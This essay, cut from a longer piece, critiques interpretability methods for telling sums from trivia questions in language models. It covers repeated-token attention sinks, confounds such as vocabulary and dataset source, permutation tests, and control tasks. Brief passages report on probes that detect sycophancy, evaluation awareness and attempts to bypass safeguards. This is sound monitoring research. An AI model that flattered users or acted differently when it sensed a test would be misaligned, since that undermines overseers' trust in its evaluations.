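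An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowered intrinsic dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the earlier study measured the cloud formed by the last tokens of many prompts, whereas theirs measured the cloud formed by all the tokens in one prompt. Intrinsic dimension is typically around 40 for the first kind of cloud and around 10 for the second. Both findings can be right, since shuffling could make the tokens within a text more varied and the endings of different texts more alike. A prediction that shuffling raises intrinsic dimension is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which points are in the cloud.

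The estimate is also unsuitable for most panels because their prompts are too short. Viswanathan and colleagues consider it reliable from about 500 tokens, and "What is the capital of Peru?" has fewer than ten. They trained a classifier to recognise malicious prompts from the estimate's values at all layers. On one dataset, it was 97% accurate for prompts of 500 to 600 tokens but only 79% accurate for prompts of 100 to 200.

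### Why a repeated word is not a neutral zero

A prompt made of one repeated token seems like the obvious zero point for a panel. In many transformers, it is a very strange input. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ derived from the tokens so far, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. If all the tokens are the same, so are these vectors, and

$$\sum_j w_j v_j = v \sum_j w_j = v$$

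When a prompt consists only of one repeated token, the attention weights make no difference. Llama and Mistral models use a token's position only to set these weights, so position makes no difference either. Every token receives the same update in every layer, so all the hidden states stay identical. Apart from rounding, the last hidden state is the same after five repetitions as after 500.

This reduces the effective sample size. If a researcher fills the degenerate category with 200 prompts that repeat "the" between 10 and 209 times, a method that reads the last token effectively has one data point. A held-out test on them is worthless because the held-out prompts give the method the same input as the prompts used for fitting. Measures that need distances between tokens also fail, and the failure may not be visible. Rounding can leave tiny differences between the hidden states, and an estimator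 may turn the ratios of these errors into a dimension that looks normal.

In practice, most models add a marker at the start of the text, so the tokens are not all identical. But the influence of anything before the repetition fades as the number of repetitions grows. If a head gives every token equal weight, ten introductory tokens get half the total weight when ten repetitions follow them and 1% when 990 do. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with more repetitions, the last token's hidden state approaches that of the same token on its own. In the paper's experiments on Llama 2, the output of the first attention layer was close to this limit after 500 repetitions.

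The resemblance to a lone token matters because later tokens give the first token of a text far more attention than its content would justify. Researchers call this first token an attention sink. One explanation is that a head's weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect puts them where they do little harm. In Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer makes the first token's hidden state distinguishable from all the others. A few neurons in a later MLP respond to this difference and add very large numbers to the hidden state, and the resulting long vector attracts attention in the layers that follow.

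A long run of one word triggers the same process. The first attention layer produces nearly the same output for a repeated token as for a single one, so the repeated tokens activate the same neurons. The hidden states of the repeated tokens grew longer with each repetition, approaching the length of the start marker's, and in the middle layers these tokens attracted about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. When Yona and colleagues set these neurons' output to zero, the hidden states of both the start marker and the repeated tokens became much shorter, which is causal evidence that the two share a mechanism. They found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

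A large difference between sums and "the the the the" may have little to do with arithmetic. If repeated tokens have hidden states many times longer than normal, those states will dominate the mean-difference direction between the two categories, and the direction will mostly point toward or away from the attention sink. Scores based on attention or vector length will also separate the categories easily.

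Long vectors distort prompt entropy as well. The hidden states (10, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, like those in the earlier example. But the shares are now 100/101 and 1/101, so the entropy is 0.06 instead of 0.69. A low value can mean the tokens are alike or that a few hidden states are very long. The low entropy that Skean and colleagues found for repeated tokens in the middle layers of Pythia-410M could have either cause. A researcher could find out which by scaling each hidden state to length 1 and recalculating the entropy.

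### Identical loops with different causes

Loops in a model's output are a further problem for treating "degenerate" as one cognitive regime. Mahaut and Franzon compared two ways of making Pythia-1.4B produce exactly the same loop. In one, the loop arose by itself after ordinary text. In the other, they took the repeated sequence out of its context and gave it to the model twice in a row, so the model could continue by copying.

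Although the outputs were the same, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start only after ordinary text. When it had to pick up the pattern from the prompt, the probabilities began much lower and rose over the first few cycles.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely alternative. Two heads supported both kinds of loop, a third supported only loops that arose after ordinary text, and a fourth supported only copied loops. Many heads contributed a little to the loops after ordinary text. For copied loops, most heads contributed almost nothing and a few favoured the alternative token. These estimates do not establish what would happen to a loop if a head were removed.

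If a method gives different scores to two identical loops, it may be detecting a real difference in how the model processes them. A researcher who expects the same score for all repetitive text would wrongly count this as an error. A method that recognises copied loops may also miss loops that arise by themselves, so a degenerate category should include both kinds, with separate results for each.

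### A quality score that loops mislead

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, provide an example of what can happen when a score meets degenerate output. Their score, TokenProbe, is meant to indicate how good a model's written reasoning is. It is the share of tokens in a response to which the model gave an above-average log probability, where the average is over that response:

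$$\text{TokenProbe} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\ell_t > \bar{\ell}\,]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $\ell_t$ is the log probability of token $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log probability. The idea is that high-probability tokens are the useful ones, while low-probability tokens are often digressions.

Loops are a problem for this score because a few tokens at the start of a response can determine whether a loop gets almost the best possible score or the worst. Suppose a response starts with 10 difficult tokens, each with a log probability of −2, and continues with 90 looping tokens at −0.01. The average is −0.21, all the looping tokens are above it, and the score is 0.90. If the loop goes on for 990 tokens, the score rises to 0.99. But if every token in the response has a log probability of exactly −0.01, none is above the average and the score is 0.

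Zeng and colleagues encountered this when they trained Qwen3 models on shortened solutions written by other models. The table shows the average score for right and wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, before and after training.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Phi-4 solutions | 0.810 | 0.891 |
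| Qwen3-4B, trained on Qwen solutions | 0.800 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Phi-4 solutions | 0.789 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Qwen solutions | 0.782 | 0.852 |

Right answers scored slightly higher in the original models, but after the training, wrong answers scored higher in all four cases, by a much wider margin. Zeng and colleagues attribute the reversal to loops. They examined 30 wrong and 10 right responses from the 4B model trained on Phi-4 solutions. The longest unbroken run of tokens with above-average probability was 7,522 in the wrong responses, close to the limit of 8,192 tokens per response, and 124 in the right ones.

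One of the 4B models, asked to simplify a fraction, wrote "6.25-0.25" 286 times in a row. On another problem, an 8B model kept writing towers of exponents until it reached the limit, and scored 0.969 without giving an answer the researchers could extract. A model can also score high without looping. One scored 0.948 by testing whole numbers one after another as divisors of 284, which is repetitive but doesn't repeat the same text.

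Zeng and colleagues had also shortened the training solutions by dropping low-probability passages. This removed most of the phrases the models use to check themselves, such as "Wait", which tend to have low probability. They now advise checking that the score still tracks correctness after any change in training. Running the score on a few artificial loops takes only minutes and would have exposed the weakness earlier.

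### What a failure or a pass is worth

When a method fails on degenerate prompts, the failure usually narrows down what the method measures. If a score for computation is as high on random tokens as on sums, it probably reflects something both have, such as rare tokens or low predictability. If it is high only on repeated tokens, the attention sink is an obvious possible cause. A researcher should first check that the model isn't doing the computation on the degenerate prompts, because a score that stays high on shuffled sums may be correct if the model still solves them.

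Undefined values also count as results. If a measure is undefined for 40 of 200 repeated-token prompts and the code silently drops them, the reported average covers only the 160 prompts for which the measure is defined.

Passing is much less informative, because degenerate text is unusual in many ways. The ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens is 0.05 for twenty repetitions of "the" and near 1 for most short questions, and calculating it doesn't require a language model. Average surprisal will pick out random tokens just as easily. A method that detects any one of these properties will separate the degenerate category from the others.

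The easy comparisons can also inflate a panel's overall score. Suppose a method recognises every degenerate prompt but can only guess between sums and trivia. With equal numbers in the three categories, it will label 67% of the prompts correctly, twice the 33% expected from chance. Its AUROC will be 1.0 for sums against degenerate prompts, 1.0 for trivia against degenerate prompts and 0.5 for sums against trivia, for an average of 0.83. Both scores are well above chance even though the method can't tell sums from trivia, so researchers should report the three comparisons separately.

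Degenerate prompts can be more useful for comparing mathematics with factual recall if the researcher makes them from the panel's own questions. Shuffling the words of every sum and trivia question keeps each category's digits, names and lengths but removes most of what the model could calculate or recall. If a method separates the two categories with an AUROC of 0.95 on both the original and shuffled questions, the tokens alone are enough to explain its success. If the AUROC falls to 0.6 on the shuffled questions, and the model can no longer answer them, the method depends on something that word order makes possible.

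## Length, vocabulary, format and source as rival explanations

A method can tell sums from trivia questions by length, vocabulary, format or source, without detecting any process. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines a confound as a variable that correlates with the label, is encoded in the data, and is not the researcher's main interest. Length is therefore not a confound if sums and trivia questions are equally long, or if the method's output does not vary with length. Because the definition also depends on the research question, mathematical vocabulary is a confound for someone studying computation but the signal for someone studying how a model represents topics.

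### Length and vocabulary in a panel of 400 prompts

Nabi first compared MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with PopQA. The hidden states formed two clean groups in a PCA plot. But a classifier given only the number of tokens in each prompt had an accuracy of 0.965 and an AUROC of 0.994, because the mathematics problems are much longer than PopQA's questions.

Pairing each problem with a question of nearly the same length left only 20 prompts, too few to test a probe with 1,024 weights. Nabi therefore added GSM8K and TriviaQA, which gave 97,477 prompts after deduplication, and used ten-token length bins to choose 200 prompts of each kind with similar lengths. The table gives the held-out results for Qwen3-0.6B.

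| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| Words only (TF-IDF) | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Hidden states, best layer | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Length still does better than guessing, perhaps because two prompts in the same bin can differ by up to nine tokens. Vocabulary is the bigger problem. TF-IDF counts how often each word occurs in a prompt and gives more weight to rare words. In a common version, the value for word $w$ in prompt $x$ is

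$$\mathrm{tfidf}(w, x) = n(w, x)\, \log \frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $n(w,x)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the prompt, $N$ is the number of prompts and $N_w$ is the number of prompts that contain the word. With 400 prompts, a word that occurs in 390 of them gets 0.03 per occurrence, and a word that occurs in 8 gets 3.91. A classifier that uses these values can't add two numbers or look up a fact, yet it put 384 of the 400 prompts in the right category. The hidden states sorted 399 correctly, so the evidence for anything beyond vocabulary comes down to 15 prompts.

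The separation also appears suspiciously early. After the first of 28 layers, the mean-difference direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992, almost the same as TF-IDF. By then, the last token has received information from the rest of the prompt only once, through attention heads that take weighted averages of single-token vectors. Such an average is fairly similar to a weighted word count, and one layer can do little multi-step computation. Nabi also thinks the early layers probably reflect surface form. Later layers may well represent something else, but AUROC can't show whether they do, because it could rise by only about 0.008 after the first layer.

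Nabi argues that a mixture of cues is unlikely because a single direction classifies as well as the full probe. If the model encoded length, topic and format along separate directions, the full probe should do better by combining them. However, one direction can also combine cues. If long prompts have a high first number in their hidden states and mathematical words produce a high second number, the direction (1, 1) picks up both. A linear probe for two categories also reduces each hidden state to one weighted sum, so the direction of its weights should do as well as the probe.

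Vocabulary could also explain why the AUROC stayed at 1.00 after reinforcement learning, even though the mean-difference direction rotated. The direction hardly moved in the earliest layers, but around layer 15 its cosine similarity with the original fell to 0.17, an angle of 80 degrees. The prompts were the same after training, so a new probe could again use any cue in their wording. The stable AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model kept two ways of processing separate. The rotation may not be specific to reasoning and recall, because the hidden states as a whole moved a great deal in the later layers and Nabi did not measure how far unrelated directions rotated.

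### What beating a word count shows

A probe can beat TF-IDF by recognising topics better. Suppose the word "hypotenuse" appears in a held-out problem but in none of the prompts used for fitting. The TF-IDF classifier has no weight for that word. The language model's training text contained it many times near "triangle" and "angle", so the model's hidden state for this problem will probably resemble its hidden states for other geometry problems. The probe then classifies the prompt correctly, but this isn't evidence that the model has calculated anything.

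The TF-IDF classifier also had little training data, since each fit in Nabi's study used 320 prompts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labelled examples and 0.904 when trained on about 5,000. Nabi could have fitted the classifier on the roughly 97,000 prompts outside the panel. It might then have sorted nearly all of the 400 panel prompts correctly, which would have left the hidden states little advantage.

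A probe's wide margin over a word-count baseline such as TF-IDF is more informative when there is a good reason to expect word counts to fail. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF reached 0.83 on sentiment and a probe on hidden states reached 0.97. The researchers attribute the gap to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. TF-IDF alone reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because such texts contain distinctive words.

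A probe's small advantage over a text baseline is easy to overinterpret. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with TF-IDF on the text of the answers. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma-3-12B and by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers reasonably suspect that the Gemma probe relies partly on surface features. They also conclude that the hidden states, particularly in Llama, contain at least some structure that the text alone does not reveal. That conclusion is too strong, because the model computes its hidden states from text. The margin shows that TF-IDF missed something, which a stronger text classifier might have found.

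The baseline should also include all the text the model has processed. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probes did only slightly better than TF-IDF on the prompt, and afterwards they did much better. This is good evidence that the prompt's vocabulary doesn't already reveal the decision. But by then the model had also processed its own reasoning, which wasn't in the TF-IDF baseline. The baseline would have to include that reasoning to show whether the hidden states add anything to it.

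### When each category comes from one dataset

If each category of a panel comes from its own dataset, a probe can use anything that distinguishes the datasets. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, set out to show that this had misled researchers. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions for each of three types of reasoning:

| Type | What it involves | Dataset | Answer options |
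|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Applying a rule to reach a necessary conclusion | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 |
| Induction | Generalising from observed cases | ARC-Challenge | 4 |
| Abduction | Finding the best explanation of an observation | αNLI | 2 |

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% held-out accuracy. A probe for the source dataset necessarily also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels are identical except for their names.

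Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the hidden states. They used a regression to predict each number in the hidden state from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on the residuals was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

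The result can't support that conclusion, because removing the effect of the source removes the label too. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 4, 5 and 6 for three deductive questions and 0, 1 and 2 for three inductive ones. If a regression knows the source, its best prediction for each question is the average of its dataset, here 5 and 1. The residuals are

$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{\text{source}(i)}$$

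which gives −1, 0 and 1 for the deductive questions and −1, 0 and 1 for the inductive ones. The residuals would be the same whether the original gap of 4 came from LogiQA's long passages or from a mechanism that the model uses only for deduction.

The same happens in every dimension of the hidden state. Once all three types have the same average, the best-fitting linear probe has weights of zero and performs at chance. Sahoo and colleagues used a form of regression that shrinks its predictions slightly, so their averages were not exactly equal, but the probe would still have scored close to chance even on a model with three completely separate reasoning mechanisms.

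Psychologists have long made the same mistake when comparing groups of people. Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, imagine a study that compares basketball skill in third and fourth graders and "controls" for age. Age and grade are so closely correlated that removing the effect of age also removes most of the effect of grade. They also quote a more extreme example from a textbook, in which the Himalayas are no higher than the Catskills after an adjustment for atmospheric pressure.

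In their limitations section, Sahoo and colleagues concede that including the source may have removed real signal along with format. They suggest removing only option count and response length, but leave this to future work. That analysis would be fairer, but LogiQA's passages and ARC's science questions would still differ in vocabulary, and response length may itself depend on how the model reasons. With these datasets, no one can tell whether the probe detects reasoning or the source, so the results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

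Another figure in the paper seems to be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of answer options was 33.3% accurate, and they take this as a sign that option count is easy to exploit. But an accuracy of 33.3% would mean that option count was useless. Every question with two options is abductive, so labeling them all that way gives 250 correct answers. Labeling every question with four options deductive gives another 250, so the accuracy should be 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. Option count alone doesn't explain the separation, though, because a probe still distinguished LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly.

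### The traces and the steering test

Sahoo and colleagues also offer two pieces of evidence that don't depend on the regression. They wrote a short description of each type of reasoning and used the model's last layer to turn the descriptions and the model's written solutions, or traces, into vectors. They assigned each trace to the description it most resembled. The assigned type matched the intended one for 42.5% of traces, against 33.3% by chance, and they concluded that the model reasons in largely the same way on all three datasets.

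The paper's criterion, set in advance, was that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy. By that criterion, the result is evidence against a uniform strategy. With 750 traces, the standard error around 33.3% is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. This small difference is very unlikely to be luck, but it could come from vocabulary, for example if the word "conclusion" occurs both in LogiQA questions and in the description of deduction. A low figure wouldn't show a uniform strategy either, because a model can apply a rule without using any of the terms in the description, such as "modus ponens". The paper acknowledges that the comparison may miss subtle differences in reasoning.

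In the steering test, the researchers took questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the mean-difference vector between two types of reasoning to its hidden states. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random vectors of the same length. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the mean-difference vector, so

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} = 0.286$$

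Sahoo and colleagues say this confirms that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning. But they used at most 15 questions, so the difference amounts to about one more correct answer. With only 20 random vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the mean-difference vector had to beat all of them to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. A test this small would miss most real effects. More correct answers are also only an indirect sign that the model has switched types of reasoning.

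### Matching and regression

The most direct remedy for a confound is to make the categories equal on it. If a researcher does this by discarding prompts, few may remain, as Nabi found when strict matching left 20. The remaining prompts may also be unusual. In an example Miller and Chapman discuss, a researcher who picks schoolboys and schoolgirls of equal weight gets light boys and heavy girls, who don't represent boys and girls in general. Similarly, matching MATH-500 with PopQA on length selects short problems and long trivia questions. If the short problems are also the easy ones, the model is more likely to have memorised them, and the panel loses some of its intended contrast.

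Discarding data to remove a confound can make categories look more separable than they are. Snoek and colleagues tried to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people without relying on brain size, which is larger in men on average. When they kept only a subset of people in which gender and brain size were uncorrelated, accuracy was higher than it should have been. Their simulations showed that this kind of selection tends to drop the people who are hardest to classify. Snoek and colleagues prefer to balance a confound before collecting the data. This is often impossible with patients, but fairly easy with prompts because researchers can write new ones.

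*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a direction on 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in the same style and at similar length, but one presented it as a test and the other as a request from a user. The paper then applied the direction to four other datasets. Pairs like these remove differences in topic and length almost completely, but the wording that indicates a test still differs, so the direction may respond to words like "benchmark" and not to how the model interprets them. Sixteen pairs also cover very few ways of phrasing a test.

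A significance test is a poor way to check a match. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) points out that such a test does not measure how strongly the confound affects the outcome. In its simulations, researchers who relied on these tests would have rejected sound comparisons as confounded in at least half of studies. Small panels carry the opposite risk, because a test on 20 prompts can easily miss a large difference in length. Nabi's length-only classifier is a better check because it measures how much of the separation could come from length.

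Regression can be a reasonable alternative to matching when the categories overlap on the confound, as lengths do in Nabi's final panel. The researcher estimates how each number in the hidden state changes with length and subtracts the estimated change. Adding length to the probe's inputs instead doesn't help. As Snoek and colleagues explain, this gives the classifier another input to use, and its accuracy still doesn't show which input it relied on.

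Regression introduces its own error if the researcher fits it on all the data at once. In the brain scans, this sometimes pushed accuracy significantly below chance. For example, if the residuals in each of two categories are −1, 0 and 1, both categories average 0. Holding out the 1 from one category leaves two residuals that average −0.5. The probe then learns to associate low values with that category and puts the held-out prompt in the other one. Snoek and colleagues removed the bias by fitting the regression only on the classifier's training data in each round of testing. Removing a confound can also leak information into the corrected data, a problem described in *Confound-leakage* (2022).

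In the analysis of LogiQA, ARC and αNLI, every deductive question comes from LogiQA, so even a correctly fitted regression could not have separated the effect of deduction from the effect of the source.

### Testing on other datasets

A researcher can leave the confounds in place and test whether the separation carries over to data where they differ. Nabi's panel has two datasets on each side, so a researcher could fit a probe on GSM8K against PopQA and test it on MATH-500 against TriviaQA. A probe that had learned to recognise GSM8K's shopping trips and hourly wages would have few of those cues to use in MATH-500. The other pairings allow three more tests of this kind. Nabi instead mixed all four datasets in both fitting and testing. Hong and colleagues did a form of this test when they found that one direction separated reasoning from memory across many datasets.

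Accuracy can be misleading when a probe is tested on new datasets. If their hidden states are all shifted in one direction, a threshold from the old datasets may put every prompt in the same category, even if the probe still ranks them perfectly. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. The main weakness of testing on new datasets is that they may share the old confound. GSM8K and MATH-500 are both full of numbers, so a probe that detects digits would pass all four tests.

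The surface baseline should go through the same test. A small study published as a forum post, *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, does this with topics. In the study, Llama 3.2 3B wrote in five styles, such as by analogy or by contrast, with instructions to keep the prose format the same. A classifier using the model's internal activity identified the style about 70% of the time, and one using TF-IDF on the finished text did so 68% of the time.

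The author then tested both the internal features and TF-IDF on topics absent from the fitting data. After an extra step that trained a small neural network to separate the styles, the internal features reached 78% and TF-IDF fell to 14%. This suggests that the model's activity contains information about style that doesn't depend on topic. But 14% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five styles, and TF-IDF had been almost perfect on the fitting texts, so the network had probably memorised their vocabulary. A simpler TF-IDF classifier might have done better on new topics, which would make the real margin smaller than 64 points.

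### Crossing topic with process

In a crossed design, every value of the confound occurs with every category. To separate topic from process, a panel needs four kinds of prompt:

| | Recall | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical topic | Who proved Fermat's Last Theorem? | What is 158 − 67? |
| Everyday topic | What is the capital of Peru? | If yesterday was Tuesday, what day will it be in five days? |

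The question about Fermat is full of mathematical vocabulary, but a model can answer it with a stored name. The question about Tuesday has no digits and could come up in any conversation, but the answer, Monday, requires counting. Suppose a method gives these average scores (invented numbers):

| | Recall | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical topic | 6 | 8 |
| Everyday topic | 2 | 4 |

An ordinary panel contains only the subtraction and capital prompts, so the researcher would see a difference of 8 − 2 = 6 and might attribute all of it to computation. In the full table, computation adds 2 points within each topic and a mathematical topic adds 4. If the everyday computation prompts scored 2 instead of 4, the method would respond to written arithmetic but not to counting days, and "computation" would be too broad a name for what it detects.

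In this panel, a researcher can safely remove the effect of topic. The mathematical prompts average 7 and the everyday ones 3. Subtracting these averages gives −1 for recall and 1 for computation in both rows, so the difference of 2 between them remains. A prompt's topic doesn't help predict whether it involves recall or computation, because each topic has equal numbers of both. In the study of Qwen3-14B, by contrast, the source determined the label.

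The researcher can check a probe the same way, by training it to separate recall from computation on the mathematical prompts and testing it on the everyday ones. A probe that relies on digits should then have an AUROC of about 0.5, since neither everyday question contains digits. The four examples are still flawed because only a recall question starts with "Who". With many prompts per cell, a TF-IDF classifier trained to separate recall from computation would reveal such cues, and the researcher could rewrite the prompts until the classifier did little better than chance.

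Some combinations are hard to find in existing data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crosses the purpose of a prompt with its format, which requires real users' requests in the form of benchmark questions. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. For casual test questions, they took the opening turns of dialogues from a different dataset. A probe might therefore detect DeepSeek-V3's style or the dialogue dataset instead of a combination of purpose and format. Having the same model rewrite the prompts for all four combinations would remove the difference in style, but it would probably make all the prompts less natural.

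A crossed design can also pair an instruction with behavior that contradicts it. *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* combined a background instruction to write in a Socratic style, through questions, with a user request for plain exposition. The model wrote plain exposition. The classifier could not distinguish the model's internal activity from its activity for ordinary plain texts (50% accuracy), so it was not simply detecting the word "Socratic" in the instructions. It may still have been detecting properties of the text the model wrote, since these changed along with the process.

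Crossing requires many more prompts as the number of confounds grows, because each new two-way property doubles the number of cells. Crossing process, topic, length and the presence of digits gives 16 cells, or 800 prompts at 50 per cell. Most researchers will have to cross the confound that worries them most, match on length, and use baselines to estimate how much the remaining confounds could explain. For mathematics and factual recall, vocabulary is the obvious confound to cross, since vocabulary alone was enough to sort 96% of Nabi's prompts.

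## Separation by chance and in untrained networks

Even when researchers balance a panel on length and vocabulary, they can still get a separation by chance. A probe has many weights to adjust and researchers can try it on many layers, so a long enough search will find a separation even between two random groups of prompts. A separation can also be real but unrelated to what the model learned, because a network with random weights may show it too.

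### Why a probe can fit random labels

If three points on a sheet of paper are not all on one line, and each is labelled "sum" or "trivia" by a coin toss, a straight line can always separate the sums from the trivia questions. With four points, a line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which opposite corners share a label and neighbouring corners don't.

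Every extra number in the hidden state gives the boundary another way to tilt. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no accidental alignments, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can divide is

$$2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

If $n$ is at most $d + 1$, this equals $2^n$, the total number of possible labellings. Each of Nabi's prompts had 1,024 numbers, so the limit was 1,025 prompts, and the panel had only 400. With 2,050 prompts, a perfect fit would have been impossible for half of the labellings.

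This is why only held-out results count, but they also vary by chance. On 20 held-out prompts, guessing gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so 70% accuracy on such a small set is weak evidence.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a result as good as the one observed. The researcher shuffles the category labels among the prompts, repeats the analysis and compares the results with the one from the original labels.

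Suppose a method scores three sums and three trivia questions without using their labels, and every sum scores higher than every trivia question. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six prompts to call sums, and only one picks the three highest scores. The one-sided p-value, which is the share of labellings that do at least as well in the predicted direction, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible with three prompts per category. With five per category there are 252 labellings, so the lowest is 1/252, or about 0.004.

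If the method uses the labels to find its direction, the researcher has to recompute the direction for each shuffled labelling. In the earlier AUROC example with six invented prompts, the mean-difference direction reached 0.89. When the direction is recomputed for each of the 20 possible labellings, six of them give an AUROC of at least 0.89, so the p-value is 0.30. The average AUROC over all labellings is 0.79, not 0.5, because the direction is fitted to each labelling.

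Shuffling the labels but keeping the original scores would give a misleading p-value of 0.10, because only two labellings would do as well. Recomputing the direction also raises the lowest possible p-value to 2/20, because swapping the two category names reverses the direction and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Two hundred prompts per category allow about $10^{119}$ labellings, far too many to try. Researchers instead draw a random sample of $B$ labellings and use the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives for its own tests:

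$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled results at least as good as the real one}\}}{B + 1}$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001.

A low p-value means only that the labels are related to the hidden states in some way, which could be through digits alone.

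### The cost of choosing the best layer

Many studies test every layer and report the best one. If a researcher tests 28 layers at a threshold of 0.05, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{28} \approx 0.76$$

Each layer adds to the hidden state from the layer before, so neighbouring layers give similar results. This makes the true probability lower than 76%, but it is usually still well above 5%. Dividing the threshold by 28 would be safe, but it would ignore the similarity between layers and miss some real effects.

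A better remedy is to include the choice of layer in the permutation test. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to all 28 layers, refits the probe at each one and records only the best result. The best result with the real labels then has to beat these.

In an invented example, a probe on a small panel reaches its highest held-out AUROC, 0.68, at layer 17. With 999 shuffles, layer 17 reaches 0.68 in 30 of them, for a p-value of 0.031. But at least one layer reaches 0.68 in 240 of the shuffles, so the p-value that accounts for choosing the best layer is 0.241. The same problem arises when a researcher tries several token positions, measures or numbers of clusters, and the test should repeat those choices in each shuffle. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer on half of the prompts and test it once on the other half.

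### What counts as one observation

Ten sums and ten trivia questions of 50 tokens each have 1,000 hidden states per layer, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. The tokens of a prompt share its topic, and attention mixes the earlier ones into the later ones. If the scores of any two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ tokens from prompts of $m$ tokens are worth about

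$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations for estimating an average. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 tokens are worth 39. With $\rho = 1$, they are worth 20, the number of prompts.

Treating tokens as independent can also invalidate a held-out test. Suppose a researcher gives each prompt a random label, copies it to all the prompt's tokens, and divides the tokens at random between fitting and testing. The probe may score far above chance because it was fitted on other tokens from the same prompts. Keeping all of a prompt's tokens on the same side of the split prevents this, and a permutation test should likewise shuffle labels between whole prompts.

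Even a sound result about particular prompts may not extend to new ones. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a version of this problem in language research, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would test many people on one list of words and calculate whether the result would hold for other people, but then claim that it held for words in general. Testing more people on the same list does not help, because the result may come from a few unusual words. Likewise, running a panel of 20 prompts on five models, or 100 times with different random settings, does not increase the number of prompts sampled.

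The right unit for counting sample size depends on the claim. Two hundred sums that all have the form "What is *a* + *b*?" are a large sample of additions but only one example of how to phrase a sum. Nabi's panel has 400 prompts, which is plenty for a claim about new prompts from its four datasets. For a claim about mathematics and factual recall in general, the sample is closer to two datasets of each kind. There are only six ways to label two of four datasets as mathematical, so a permutation test on whole datasets could not produce a p-value below 1/6.

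### Control tasks and selectivity

A held-out test can't rule out memorisation if the held-out items contain parts that the probe has already seen. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes that predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. Since most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, a probe could do well by recognising each word and remembering its usual label.

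To measure how easily a probe could memorise words, Hewitt and Liang built a control task:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, keeping the labels about as common as they are in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on these labels and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
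4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can only learn them word by word. The table gives the results in percent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
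| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

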